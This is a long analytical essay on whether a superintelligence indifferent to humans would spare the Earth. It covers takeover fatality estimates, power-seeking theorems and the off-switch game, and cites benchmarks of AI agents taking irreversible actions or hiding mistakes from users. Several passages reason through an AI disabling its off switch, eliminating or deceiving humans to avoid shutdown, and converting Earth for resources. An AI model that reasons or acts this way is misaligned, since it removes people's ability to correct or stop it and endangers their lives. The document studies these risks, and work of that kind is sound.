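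A superintelligence might not need the Earth's matter to capture the sun's energy. Collectors completely surrounding the sun at the Earth's distance, at one kilogram per square metre, would weigh less than Mercury. Turchin notes that the Earth's strong gravity may also make it worse to mine than the asteroids. Pulling the planet apart would take about as much energy as the sun puts out in a week, or as the Earth receives from sunlight in 45 million years. A young system confined to the Earth could therefore use only the planet's surface. A system that had captured most of the sun's output would have more than enough energy to dismantle the planet, and might want the material for computers.

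Nate Soares argues that an indifferent system could use both the sun and the Earth, and would take the energy stored in living things as long as that was more than the energy needed to collect it. He recalls, without having rechecked the calculation, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. That is roughly right for land. But all living things together contain only about as much chemical energy as the Earth receives from the sun in a day or two, so burning them would give the system a head start of a day or two at most.

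### Delay

Even a day's delay matters to a system whose goal is to fill as much of the universe as possible. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, probes travelling at almost the speed of light could only reach galaxies that are now within about 16.5 billion light-years. Each year of delay reduces that distance by about one light-year. Volume depends on the cube of distance, so the volume within reach shrinks by about 1.8 parts in ten billion per year.

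That is a smaller fraction than the Earth's share of sunlight, but of a far larger total. The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated that about 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so a system that waited a year would lose three or four of them. If each has 100 billion stars, the system would lose thousands of stars for every second it waited. By comparison, the Earth receives less than a billionth of the output of one star.

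The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, guesses that keeping humans alive would delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and thinks the delay would very likely be less than a year. He thinks this delay would probably be the AI's main loss from preserving the Earth, and he puts the total loss at less than a billionth of the resources the AI would eventually control. He doesn't derive the length of the delay, but the calculation above agrees with his estimate if the delay is less than about five years.

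Sparing the Earth might not delay a superintelligence's expansion at all, because it might be able to build its probes from Mercury or the asteroids. It would then only be postponing its use of the Earth itself. By waiting a year, it would lose one of the roughly five billion years of use before the sun becomes a red giant, or about 2 parts in ten billion of what the Earth could yield. That is far less than the 1% loss assumed in the worked example. But if the system needs the Earth's surface to build its first probes quickly, it could lose whole galaxies by waiting, and sparing the Earth would be worthwhile only if it valued the living planet more than those galaxies.

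### Side effects and human resistance

The system could also kill humans without wanting anything from them. Soares points out that if it completely surrounded the sun, the Earth would freeze. Industry on the Earth could instead heat the planet, because nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. If industry used a tenth as much power as the Earth absorbs from the sun, it would warm the planet by at least 6°C. That much power is about 600 times what people use now, but a system that started from today's level and doubled its use every year would reach it in less than ten years.

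To avoid this, the system would have to limit its industry on the Earth or move it into space early, so protecting the environment would mostly delay it. It could reduce the delay by protecting only the people. Greenblatt notes that an AI with a very weak reason to keep humans alive might boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software. He suggests that keeping humans only as software might take around a trillionth of the AI's resources, a thousandth of his upper estimate for preserving the Earth.

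Humans might also switch the system off or build a rival. Soares thinks this is reason enough for an indifferent system to kill them. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, and he expects the system would find it easier to take them apart than to protect everything it owns from whatever they built next. However, the system could greatly reduce this risk by taking control of chip factories and data centres, which would leave people less free but alive.

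The Earth is a tiny share of what a superintelligence could gain from the universe, so the system would lose far more than the Earth if humans shut it down. If everything else it could gain is worth a billion Earths, a one-in-a-billion chance of losing it is an expected loss of one Earth. In the worked example, waiting could gain the system 8% of what conversion would yield, and sparing humans could carry a risk of shutdown of up to 7.3% and still be the better choice, but only because the example left out everything beyond the Earth. With a billion Earths at stake, sparing humans is better only if it adds no more than about a 1 in 12 billion chance of shutdown. This limit applies to the difference between the two risks, since conversion is risky too. If humans can still stop the system, even a tiny difference could outweigh all the energy and matter in the Earth.

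### Would a system give up something so cheap?

In a 2024 essay, Yudkowsky argued that the small size of the Earth's share of sunlight is no reason to expect a superintelligence to give it away. He compared this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77, which is about 4.5 parts in ten billion of a $170 billion fortune. Arnault would hardly miss the money, but he wouldn't send it to a stranger without a reason, and a great many strangers could ask for the same.

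People do give up valuable things, such as land for national parks, but they do so because they enjoy the parks or care about the wildlife, and they often choose land that has few other uses. An indifferent system would need a different reason to spare the Earth.

Greenblatt agrees that if an all-powerful AI had no motive to keep humans alive, they would all die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion, but he disagrees about how likely such an AI is. Even an AI that had seized power against its developers' wishes might care about humans slightly, or others, such as aliens, might reward it for keeping them alive. Because sparing humans would take so few of the AI's resources, he thinks a very weak motive could be enough. He puts the chance that such a motive exists at about 85%, and the chance that it would then fail to protect humans at about 20%. It might fail because the AI was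 impatient, because several AIs were competing in an industrial race, or because the AI never got around to such a minor task. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives roughly a 70% chance that a weak motive exists and is enough.

He estimates that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of all living people would die on average, and the chance of human extinction would be about 25%. Industrial expansion accounts for 15 percentage points of that. About five more come from the takeover itself, since AIs might kill people to win or to stay in power. Another four come from AIs that want to kill people or do something equivalent to killing them, perhaps because humans featured so heavily in their training. He calls the topic very speculative and his notes "pretty low-effort".

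These estimates average over AIs with many different motives, so they aren't estimates for an indifferent system. Greenblatt, Soares and Yudkowsky would all expect such a system to kill humans if nobody gave it an incentive to keep them.

A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* doubted that it would help if an AI cared slightly about the Earth. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. In the same way, if preserving the Earth means giving up a galaxy, an AI that cares slightly about the Earth will still choose the galaxy, unless each extra galaxy is worth less to it than the one before.

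Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he meant being willing to give up a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, which seemed quite natural to him. Even relatively utilitarian people, he said, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an additional galaxy. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state that seeks power may not destroy all its competitors, because it may give some weight to the welfare of their people. But a paperclip maximiser cares only about the final arrangement of matter, and Greenblatt conceded that such an AI would not care at all about keeping humans alive.

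The option value argument doesn't require a superintelligence to be generous, only to expect that sparing the Earth will gain it more than it gives up. Arnault might refuse to give away $77 but happily spend it on something he expected to be worth more. Knowledge is also worth more to a system with more resources, because it can use that knowledge in more places. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the system would learn from living things how to use the sun's energy more efficiently by one part in ten million. On average, that is worth one part in a billion of the sun's output, or more than twice the Earth's share of sunlight.

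So a system with enormous resources could have a good reason to use some of them for a small chance of a small improvement, but only if it couldn't get that improvement from an archive or its own research.

### Whose options the system would keep open

A superintelligence that is indifferent to humans may be able to keep more of its own options open by taking options away from them. Proponents of the option value argument emphasise that killing humans closes off options, but only its own options matter to such a system.

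Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a theorem about agents that keep their options open. In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. The list of rewards represents the agent's goal, and an optimal policy is a plan that earns as much reward as possible. To find out what is optimal for most goals, they shuffle a list of rewards among the states and compare how many of the resulting goals favour each action.

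Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a room with three places where it can stay. It cares only about where it ends up, and the four possible end points have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. Shutting down is optimal only if it has the reward of 4, which is true in a quarter of the possible orders. In the other three quarters, the agent should enter the room. The general result is that if one action's options include a copy of another's, with the states relabelled, at least as many shuffled goals favour the action with more options. (The theorem also places some conditions on how the states connect.)

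A theorem by Turner and colleagues seems to support sparing living things. In their example of a robot crossing a room that contains a vase, the theorem suggests that optimal policies tend not to break the vase immediately, because that would reduce the available options. Likewise, a system that spares the Earth can still convert it later.

But the theorem also implies that agents tend to avoid shutdown, and humans are the ones who might shut the system down. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents that care about the distant future tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, though they admit that they don't yet formally understand if, when or why seeking power tends to disempower others. The theorem may also fail to rank sparing the Earth against converting it. If sparing it preserves the living Earth but the delay puts distant galaxies out of reach, each choice has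 options that the other lacks, and neither set of options has to contain a copy of the other.

The theorem also differs from the waiting rule in who is uncertain. The waiting rule applies when the system itself doesn't know what the living Earth is worth to it. In the theorem, the agent acts optimally for its rewards, and only the people trying to predict its behaviour may be unsure what those rewards are, so a robot that knew it had no use for the vase would have no reason to steer around it.

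Thorstad objects that we can infer little about what a particular agent will do from facts about shuffled goals. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that entering it is at least as good as any other choice for most shuffled goals. A sophisticated agent would probably realise that Dreamland's states are all much the same.

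Counting the living Earth's options runs into the same problem. Treating every possible position of every beetle as a separate state would give an enormous number of options, but a paperclip maximiser would have no preference among them.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what a superintelligence would probably do if its desires were chosen at random from all possible desires. He finds three biases: towards acts that leave less to chance, towards preserving its current desires, and towards acts that give it more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources. Something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he wouldn't give up the time it would take. A system whose only goal was to bring someone a quart of milk as soon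 as possible would be slower if it stopped to repurpose that person's atoms.

This weakens the case for predicting conversion, but it does little to show that humans would survive. According to Thorstad, Gallow argues that disempowering humans might close off options by leaving the system with fewer agents to interact with. But humans are unpredictable, so a bias against leaving things to chance might be a reason to control or remove them. All three biases are weak, since they only make some acts more likely than a random choice would.

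Christian Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, argues that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But he proves that no measure of this kind of power can rank every pair of options. We often have to know what an agent wants to say which option gives it more power. This may be true of a choice between keeping the living Earth and reaching more galaxies.

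Tarsney thinks the claim is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. A superintelligence might well have that chance. But it is easier to predict that such a system would take control than what it would do with the Earth once humans could no longer threaten it.

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen rejects the idea of a superintelligence that plans everything around a single goal because of the frame problem: there are far too many possible actions and consequences for any computer to check. An AI that tried to remove every obstacle to paperclip production could never finish, because it would have to consider hurricanes, rust, termites and nesting birds as well as humans, and work out how its solutions affected one another. For example, replacing wood with metal to stop termites increases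 the risk of rust. He says language models avoid the problem by considering only steps that seem plausible given what people have written, so they would never suggest making paperclips out of people.

An AI doesn't need to remove every obstacle to be dangerous to humans. Chess programs beat the best human players without checking every possible game, by concentrating on promising moves. Developers also train language models with reinforcement learning, which rewards actions based on their results and can make a model more likely to take steps that would have seemed implausible at first.

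Heylighen's objection would also weaken the option value argument. A system that couldn't list every possible obstacle couldn't list everything that might prove useful either, so it would struggle to estimate how likely living things were to be worth keeping. It might still preserve them as a rule of thumb, but it would first have to learn that rule, most likely from people who cared about living things for their own sake.

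## What remains of the reason once the system has learned

A system that spares the Earth to learn what living things are worth loses that reason as it learns. In the worked example, where there is a 1% chance that life is valuable, the system converts the Earth in 99 cases out of 100 once it has learned the answer. In the remaining case, it keeps the Earth because it has found a use for it, and no longer for the option value.

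### How long the uncertainty lasts

That example had the system learn the whole truth at once. Suppose instead that it studies living things in rounds. Each round costs 0.01, and if life is valuable, each round has an even chance of revealing it. A discovery would gain the system 9, because it would keep an Earth worth 10 instead of converting it for 1. Every round that finds nothing makes a later discovery less likely:

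| Rounds without a discovery | Chance that life is valuable | Expected gain from another round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.045 |
| 1 | 0.50% | 0.023 |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.011 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.006 |

The expected gain from a fourth round is too small to justify running it, so the system stops after three. It then converts the Earth, even though it still puts the chance that life is valuable at about 1 in 800.

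A system that doesn't need the Earth's surface to expand would lose only about 2 parts in ten billion by waiting a year. But if it completed one round a year, it would still give up after 28 fruitless years, because each failed round roughly halves its estimate. If it had only a 1% chance per year of recognising life's value, it would continue for about 1,500 years. In this example, humans gain more time from the system learning slowly than from it losing little by waiting, and a superintelligence would presumably learn fast. It might wait longer if it expected much better instruments later.

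One commenter on the 2023 letter replied in the voice of an indifferent AI. This AI would probably keep humans in some form until it knew they weren't helpful, since keeping them would take few resources. But its top priority would be working out its strategy, and it expected to be able to think of everything eventually. It warned humans not to rely on its present uncertainty for long, unless they had a more concrete reason to believe it would need them.

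The system could not learn everything by thinking. For example, it could not work out the genome of a beetle that no one has collected. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes another limit in a blog post, *Humble Superintelligence* (2026). To predict another superintelligence, a system might have to carry out all of the other's reasoning itself, so neither could reliably foresee what the other would do. But this uncertainty gives the system a reason to keep humans only if keeping them would reduce it. If the system could never settle a question, it would gain nothing by waiting for the answer.

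### A subject that never runs out

In the LessWrong discussion that recorded Vinge's idea of humans as a backup, another commenter gave a concrete reason of the kind the imaginary AI asked for. Like Turchin, they expected superintelligences to study the human past for clues about aliens. They thought even one that wanted only gold atoms would do this, since hostile aliens could destroy it and the information might be vital. The commenter thought humans were such a deep clue that studying them could take billions of years, though they weren't overwhelmingly confident of this.

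If that is right, learning wouldn't end the system's reason to keep humans, because there would always be more to learn. Someone objected that a single generation of living people would provide more than enough data. Another reply was that even if the subject is inexhaustible, studying it has to be the best use of the system's resources. The system could also learn by creating new life forms and experimenting on them, or by raising a few humans and putting them through many scenarios.

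A third commenter expected each additional unit of resources to yield fewer useful insights, so the system would spend only a tiny share of its resources on the subject. That share might still be enough to preserve the Earth, which is itself a tiny share of what an interstellar civilisation would control. The bigger difficulty is that the system could spend it on simulations and experiments instead of on the Earth and its people. The original commenter also conceded that human history would matter less once the system had met advanced aliens.

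### Doubt about its own goals

The 2023 letter also suggests that a superintelligence might not fully understand what it wants. Training can give a system a different goal from the one its developers intended, and the system may not notice. It might even have hidden part of its goal from itself. For example, a system that hated seeing a certain word could delete that fact from its code, so that no enemy could use the word for blackmail. The letter asks the system not to annihilate humanity until it is extremely confident that it understands itself.

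A 1% chance that the system's real goal makes living humans worth 10 would justify waiting, just as a 1% chance of a useful discovery in biology would. But the system would need some reason to think that a hidden goal favoured humans rather than something else. Its human origins might be such a reason, since people chose its training data and rewarded its behaviour. If it discovered that it cared about humans, it would not have been an indifferent system to begin with.

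A superintelligence could also investigate its goals by examining its own code and training records, which might not require living people. People would matter more if they knew something about its goals that it could learn only from them.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied a case of this kind. A robot wants whatever a human wants but isn't sure what that is. It is considering an action, and it can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or tell the human its plan and wait for the human to either allow the action or switch the robot off.

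Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10, and only the human knows which. If the robot is off, the result is worth 0. The robot's choices are then worth:

- Act at once: (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 10) = 2
- Switch itself off: 0
- Wait for the human: (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 0) = 6

The robot should wait. Its incentive to leave the switch alone is 4, the difference in value between waiting and its next best choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this incentive is never negative if the human always chooses correctly, and that it is positive if the robot also thinks the action could be either good or bad. They compare the proof to the theorem about free information, because the human's decision works like a free test of whether the action is good.

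The incentive to wait shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If it is 99% sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9. If it is certain, acting and waiting are worth the same.

Human mistakes can then make waiting the worse choice. Suppose the human chooses wrongly 5% of the time. At 60% confidence, waiting is worth 5.5, still much more than the 2 from acting at once. At 99%, waiting is worth only 9.4, which is less than acting at once. With these numbers, the robot prefers to wait only while its confidence is below 95%, that is, while it thinks it is more likely to be wrong than the human is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. A later analysis, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), also finds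 that if the human isn't fully rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

The game offers little protection from a paperclip maximiser. The robot in the game waits because it can learn about its own goal from the human's choice. If the human chose by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth only 1, and the robot would act at once. A paperclip maximiser has no reason to think that people switch it off when its plans would produce too few paperclips, so it would treat shutdown as an accident to guard against.

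### Fully updated deference

Even a system that wants what humans want may not defer to them for long. The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains an objection from MIRI, Yudkowsky's organisation, to the approach of Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper. Its example is an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour but isn't sure what that colour is. The AI has a reason to ask people about the colour but not about whether they want the paperclips, and once it knows the colour, it has no reason to consult them further.

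According to the objection, the robot has a fourth choice, which is to disable the switch, study the human until it knows what the action is worth, and then decide. In the example with a 5% error rate, waiting for the human was worth 5.5. A robot that found out the truth for itself would get 6, less any value lost by studying. If that loss were below 0.5, the robot would do better to disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats the human's use of the switch as the only source of information about the goal, and that a robot with other sources might disable the switch first and learn afterwards.

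This can happen before the robot knows the answer. If it expects to understand human wishes better than people do, it has a reason to avoid shutdown now so that it can act on what it learns later. Similarly, the patient choosing between two medicines made an irreversible choice because she expected to learn something later.

Making the system permanently uncertain about its goal wouldn't prevent this, because an agent that can't learn more about its goal has no reason to listen to anyone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that such an agent behaves exactly as if it had a single known goal, the average of the possible ones. For example, a system that could never find out whether it should make paperclips or staples might fill half the universe with each. Too much uncertainty also makes a robot less useful, because it often fails to recognise which actions are worth proposing.

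The better solution would be to give the system a starting point from which it would learn what people really want, including to stay alive. It could then stop deferring to people without harming them. But that would require solving most of the alignment problem, and the resulting system wouldn't be indifferent to people. If the designers got the starting point wrong, the system would still pursue the wrong goal after learning everything it could, and it would have no uncertainty left to hold it back.

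### Building in caution

Designers could also make a system reluctant to destroy even options it expects never to use. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes two methods. Relative reachability, from Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, penalises actions that make it harder for an agent to reach desirable states of the world. Attainable utility preservation, from Alexander Turner and colleagues, penalises actions that greatly change how well the agent could pursue various other goals. The idea is that an action that greatly affects many goals probably also greatly affects the goal the designers meant to specify.

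In simplified form, attainable utility preservation scores an action as

reward − λ × (average change in how well the agent could achieve the other goals)

The formula measures each change against doing nothing. A gain in ability counts as much as a loss, so the penalty also discourages the agent from acquiring power. The designers choose λ, which sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the system has finished learning and knows that living things are worthless to it. Converting the Earth yields 1 and sparing it yields 0. The designers have given it ten other goals to consider, and conversion would reduce what it could achieve on four of them by 5 each, an average change of 2 across all ten. If λ, the strength of the penalty for such changes, is 1, conversion scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the system spares the Earth. Unlike option value, the penalty still works when nothing is left to learn. But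 if λ were below 0.5, the system would convert the Earth. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* therefore adjusts λ during operation instead of fixing it in advance.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes a more serious weakness of the penalty, which is that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options. A system that can do without humans may lose few of them by destroying humanity. Suppose that an archive would let it keep 90% of what it would otherwise lose on those four goals by converting the Earth. The average change then falls from 2 to 0.2 and conversion scores 0.8, so the system stores the archive and converts the Earth. The paper's own design first rules out actions that are unacceptable for the people in the AI's care, then lets those people's objectives decide among the rest.

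Schwitzgebel would build caution into how a superintelligence makes decisions in general. He agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that a superintelligence might well cause human extinction, but he thinks designers could reduce the risk by making it humble, cautious and multilateral. A humble system would take seriously that those who disagree with it might be right, like a professor who knows far more about Kant than an undergraduate but still allows that the student may have found a better interpretation. A cautious one would test its plans in small steps and often hold back from disruptive actions, even when it thought them best. A multilateral one would seek approval from humans and from AIs with different goals before acting.

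He argues that standard decision theory makes everyone "a decider for the world". If one person alone can bring about outcome A, then A can happen even when 99% of people prefer B, because someone who prefers A may act. An indifferent superintelligence that simply maximised expected value would be in that person's position. It would wait only if its own calculation favoured waiting, however many others objected.

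Schwitzgebel also imagines a Daoist superintelligence that values humans as a nature lover values wild animals, without interfering in their sometimes painful lives. A reader, Jared Harris, objected that this attitude could lead it to preserve natural beauty against people's wishes, or to manipulate them without their knowledge. Schwitzgebel was inclined to agree. A later comment added that a superintelligence with this attitude might feel free to manage humans or experiment on them. Asking people what they want is a better safeguard than valuing them as a nature lover would.

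All of these proposals depend on developers choosing to build in caution and getting it right. A system with a penalty for losing options keeps them partly because avoiding the penalty is one of its goals. Under the option value argument, any competent planner would be cautious by default, which is a much bolder claim.

### Whether current AI agents avoid irreversible actions

Nobody can test a superintelligence, but researchers have tested AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible action can limit every correction an agent might make later.

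*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of nearly identical tasks, one that the agent should complete and one where it should refuse or ask for clarification, for example because two records conflict. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in only 59.5% of pairs. On average, models were correct on 80.6% of the tasks they should complete but 59.1% of the others. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other.

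The models were no more careful when a task involved changing something. They correctly held back in 58.5% of those cases, compared with 61.8% when they only had to read and report information. This is evidence that the models aren't cautious by default, but it doesn't directly test how they treat irreversible changes, since many changes can be undone.

Newer models may be more careful. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September 2026, is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, such as those that cause data loss. This is the developer's own assessment, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

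Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, tested agents on tasks involving an action they could not undo. In one, a user asks the agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation. The search displays one reservation but reports that two match, so the agent might cancel the wrong person's flight. Across 16 tasks like this, 36 earlier agents went ahead with the action in 54% of runs. When the search displayed both records, they went ahead in 20%. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra opened the second record every time and never went ahead.

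But those three models acted in 93 to 100% of runs when the search gave no sign of a second record, which was reasonable because the search tool's description gave them no reason to suspect that one was missing. They acted in only 3 to 14% of runs when they saw a note that other records might match. Their caution therefore depended on a specific sign of trouble. Developers had also trained these models to help users, and the doubt was about what a user wanted. An indifferent system would have to be cautious for its own purposes, about something that might never prove useful.

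Zhao and colleagues also changed the action so that the agent could undo it, and retested 13 of the earlier agents. The agents that had held back before became more willing to act, as one would expect if they cared about keeping the choice open. But of the 12 agents that acted despite the reported second match, 11 told the user about the problem in at most half of the runs in which they acted, so the user, who could have reversed the mistake, often wouldn't have known there was one.

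## Other reasons a superintelligence might have to keep humans

Even a superintelligence that didn't care about human welfare could keep humans for reasons other than preserving its own options. It might find them interesting, need their work, gain more from trading with them than from robbing them, or expect someone else to punish it for killing them.

### Curiosity

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has worked for decades on what he calls artificial curiosity. In a 2017 interview with The Hindu, *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us*, he predicted that AIs smarter than humans would be "super interested in us" as long as they didn't understand life and civilisation.

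In his theory, an observation is interesting if studying it lets the observer describe what it has seen more briefly. The reward for studying something is

bits needed to describe it before learning − bits needed afterwards

Suppose a recording takes 1,000 bits to describe. If it is pure static, no amount of study will shorten the description, so a curious system gains nothing from it. The system also gains nothing from a song it already knows, which might take 300 bits both before and after further study. If an unfamiliar song takes 1,000 bits until the system notices its pattern and 300 after that, the system gains the 700 bits it saves. Living things contain many patterns that nobody has found yet, so they should be rewarding to study.

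The formula also implies that the reward stops once the system has found the patterns. Schmidhuber accepts this, and told The Hindu that in the long run AIs would be much more interested in each other and would leave for space, where there is a billion times more sunlight. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he compared AIs to frogs, which are mostly interested in other frogs, and said that people don't kill ants just because they are smarter than ants. His long-term case for human survival therefore depends on AIs ignoring humans. Being ignored might not keep humans safe, since people have exterminated many species without meaning to, as he acknowledges, and an AI built on Earth would probably use Earth's resources before it left.

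Yudkowsky raised a different objection with Schmidhuber at a conference in 2009. *Taking the AI's Perspective*, from If Anyone Builds It, explains that a system seeking simple explanations could build devices that turn a short number, called a seed, into a long string of apparently random digits, and then reveal the seed. If a 256-bit seed generates a million bits, learning the seed saves the system nearly a million bits at once. It could repeat this far faster than it could learn anything from a conversation with a person. Schmidhuber could try to exclude such tricks by rewarding only discoveries about things the system didn't make, but most of the many things it could then study aren't human.

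Yudkowsky and Soares think people miss this problem because curiosity and truth sound like admirable goals. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, they consider an AI that values symmetry instead of curiosity. Humans are fairly symmetrical and make a lot of wheels, which are symmetrical too, but the AI could make more symmetrical things out of the same atoms. Even if it somehow valued only human symmetry, it could clone the most symmetrical person alive and store the copies using few resources.

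When Elon Musk launched his AI company xAI in July 2023, he proposed building an AI that was as curious and truth-seeking as possible, as a safety measure. He argued that to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Shin, 2023, *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.*), and that all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined were probably less interesting.

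The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) that many scientists are also fascinated by fruit flies, but their interest seldom benefits the flies. He argued that a curious AI might find suffering as interesting as happiness, and make half of humanity suffer as a control group. He also argued that it would get bored. Scientists have occasionally built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, then returned to less pleasant experiments. Alexander predicted that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, destroy the originals, learn what it could from simulations (most of them crude), and eventually take the Earth apart to build a very large particle accelerator.

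Alexander also doubted that developers could produce the kind of curiosity Musk wanted. They can reward an AI for acting curious, but many goals lead to the same behaviour in training. An AI that wanted to know the position of every atom in the solar system would explore jungles and icy moons. Once it was powerful enough, it might prefer to empty the solar system, because it is easy to know everything about an empty one. An AI that judged how interesting things were by their complexity might replace people with random noise. Schmidhuber's formula avoids the problem with noise, since noise never becomes easier to describe, but it does not avoid the problem with seeds.

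Musk gave a newer version in an interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson, broadcast in October 2026. According to a Chinese edition, 钛媒体's *马斯克最新访谈*, he said a curious AI would want to foster humans to see what they eventually became, and that humans spreading to several planets would be more interesting than a universe without them. This is better than the 2023 version, because scans of everyone alive today would not show what their descendants will do. It would also give the AI a reason to protect a whole civilisation instead of a laboratory population. But an AI that wanted to know what civilisations become could learn more by running thousands of small or simulated ones than by watching a single real one.

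In the same interview, Musk said an AI vastly more intelligent than humans probably wouldn't care about them at all. He compared humans to chimpanzees in the jungle, whose lives people don't bother to manage. Chimpanzees are endangered, largely because people hunt them and clear their forests.

Curiosity adds something to the option value argument only if the system wants knowledge for its own sake. If it wants knowledge as a means to making paperclips, its curiosity is just the value of information, and it ends when further study is no longer worth the resources. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence would normally want knowledge only as a means. They point out in *Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?* that chess programs win without feeling anything like dedication, and a superintelligence could test hypotheses without feeling fascinated by them.

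### Human labour

A newly built superintelligence would need people to operate power stations, mine copper and replace broken parts in data centres. If everyone died tomorrow, electricity grids would begin to fail within hours or days, and the superintelligence would fail too unless robots could take over the work. This is a much stronger reason not to kill everyone than the chance that an undiscovered enzyme would prove useful. This need could protect billions of people at first, because workers at chip factories and their many suppliers depend on farmers, doctors and teachers.

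A superintelligence might not need human labor for long. The world has about 3.6 billion workers. If a system started with a million robots that could each do one person's work, and their number doubled every year, it would have as many robots as there are human workers in about 12 years. It wouldn't need that many, since much of the human workforce serves other humans. If a tenth as many were enough, it would have them in eight and a half years. These starting numbers are invented, but with steady doubling, starting with a thousandth as many robots would add only ten years.

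Depending on humans also gives the system a reason to end that dependence, because the people who run the power stations can turn them off. A system that foresaw this would want robots as early as possible, and it might persuade people to build them, since companies already want robots for their own purposes. Until the robots were ready, it would need people to be alive and working, but it could threaten or deceive them.

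### Humans as a check on errors

A superintelligence that doesn't need human labour might still benefit from having humans check its thinking. *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation* is addressed to a paperclip maximiser that Miller and Turchin suppose is running our world as a simulation. They suggest that even a superintelligence could have blind spots, left by chance or by its training, and that a mind with a different history is best placed to notice them. One of the two authors had a stroke and felt that his thinking was unaffected, but he still asked relatives he trusted to watch for lapses. They also suggest that humans could test the maximiser's plans for weaknesses before a real enemy found them.

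The main example comes from the game of Go. Researchers showed in 2022 that adding one or two pointless stones to the board could make programs modelled on AlphaZero, a superhuman game-playing system, blunder badly, but they used a search program to find those positions. In 2023, an amateur player, Kellin Pelrine, beat a leading Go program in 14 of 15 games using a tactic that another program had found. In both cases, people could understand and exploit the weaknesses but had relied on programs to find them.

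A superintelligence could build its own testers. They might share its blind spots if it trained them the way it had been trained, so it would have to vary their designs and training data. Humans would think independently in ways it had not designed, which could be useful early on. However, a few thousand capable people would be enough for this, and the system would have to trust people who might prefer its plans to fail. Miller and Turchin say that humans would have every incentive to honour that trust because their existence would depend on it. But people can act against those who hold power over their lives, as prisoners do when they try to escape from their guards.

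Musk has suggested that humans could be a more physical safeguard. In an interview on 1 December 2026, described in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most* (2026), he questioned whether a superintelligence would be resilient enough to stay reliable. He argued that humans could help if digital systems proved vulnerable, because humans cope well with the Earth's environment. This resembles Vinge's idea of humans as a backup and has the same weakness, since the survivors might not want to restore the system that failed. A superintelligence could instead guard against solar storms or faulty software by storing shielded copies of itself in several places.

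### Life as a cooling system

James Lovelock, the British scientist best known for the Gaia hypothesis, argued in *Novacene* (2019) that intelligent machines would need the rest of life. According to the hypothesis, living things help keep the Earth habitable. Plants and soil microbes, for example, speed up the weathering of rock, which removes carbon dioxide from the air. Lovelock believed that neither organic nor electronic life could last on an ocean planet much hotter than about 50°C, so he expected the machines to join humans in keeping the Earth cool.

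If he was right, a superintelligence would have a reason to preserve the biosphere that didn't depend on learning anything from it. That reason would also grow stronger over time, because the sun brightens by about 1% every 100 million years.

But plants, algae and microbes do most of this cooling. Humans currently warm the planet, so a system that wanted to keep it cool might do better without them, or at least without their power stations. It could also block 1% of the Earth's sunlight by placing a sunshade of roughly 1.5 million square kilometres, about the land area of Alaska, between the Earth and the sun. At one kilogram per square metre, the sunshade would weigh 1.5 billion tons, which is less than the world's annual steel production. People can't build one today, but it would be a minor project for a system that could surround the sun with energy collectors. Once the system had moved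 most of its hardware into space, it would have little reason to care how hot the Earth became.

### Trading with humans

Even if a superintelligence could do everything better than humans, it might prefer to buy some things from them. In economics, a producer has a comparative advantage in whatever it can make by giving up the least of something else.

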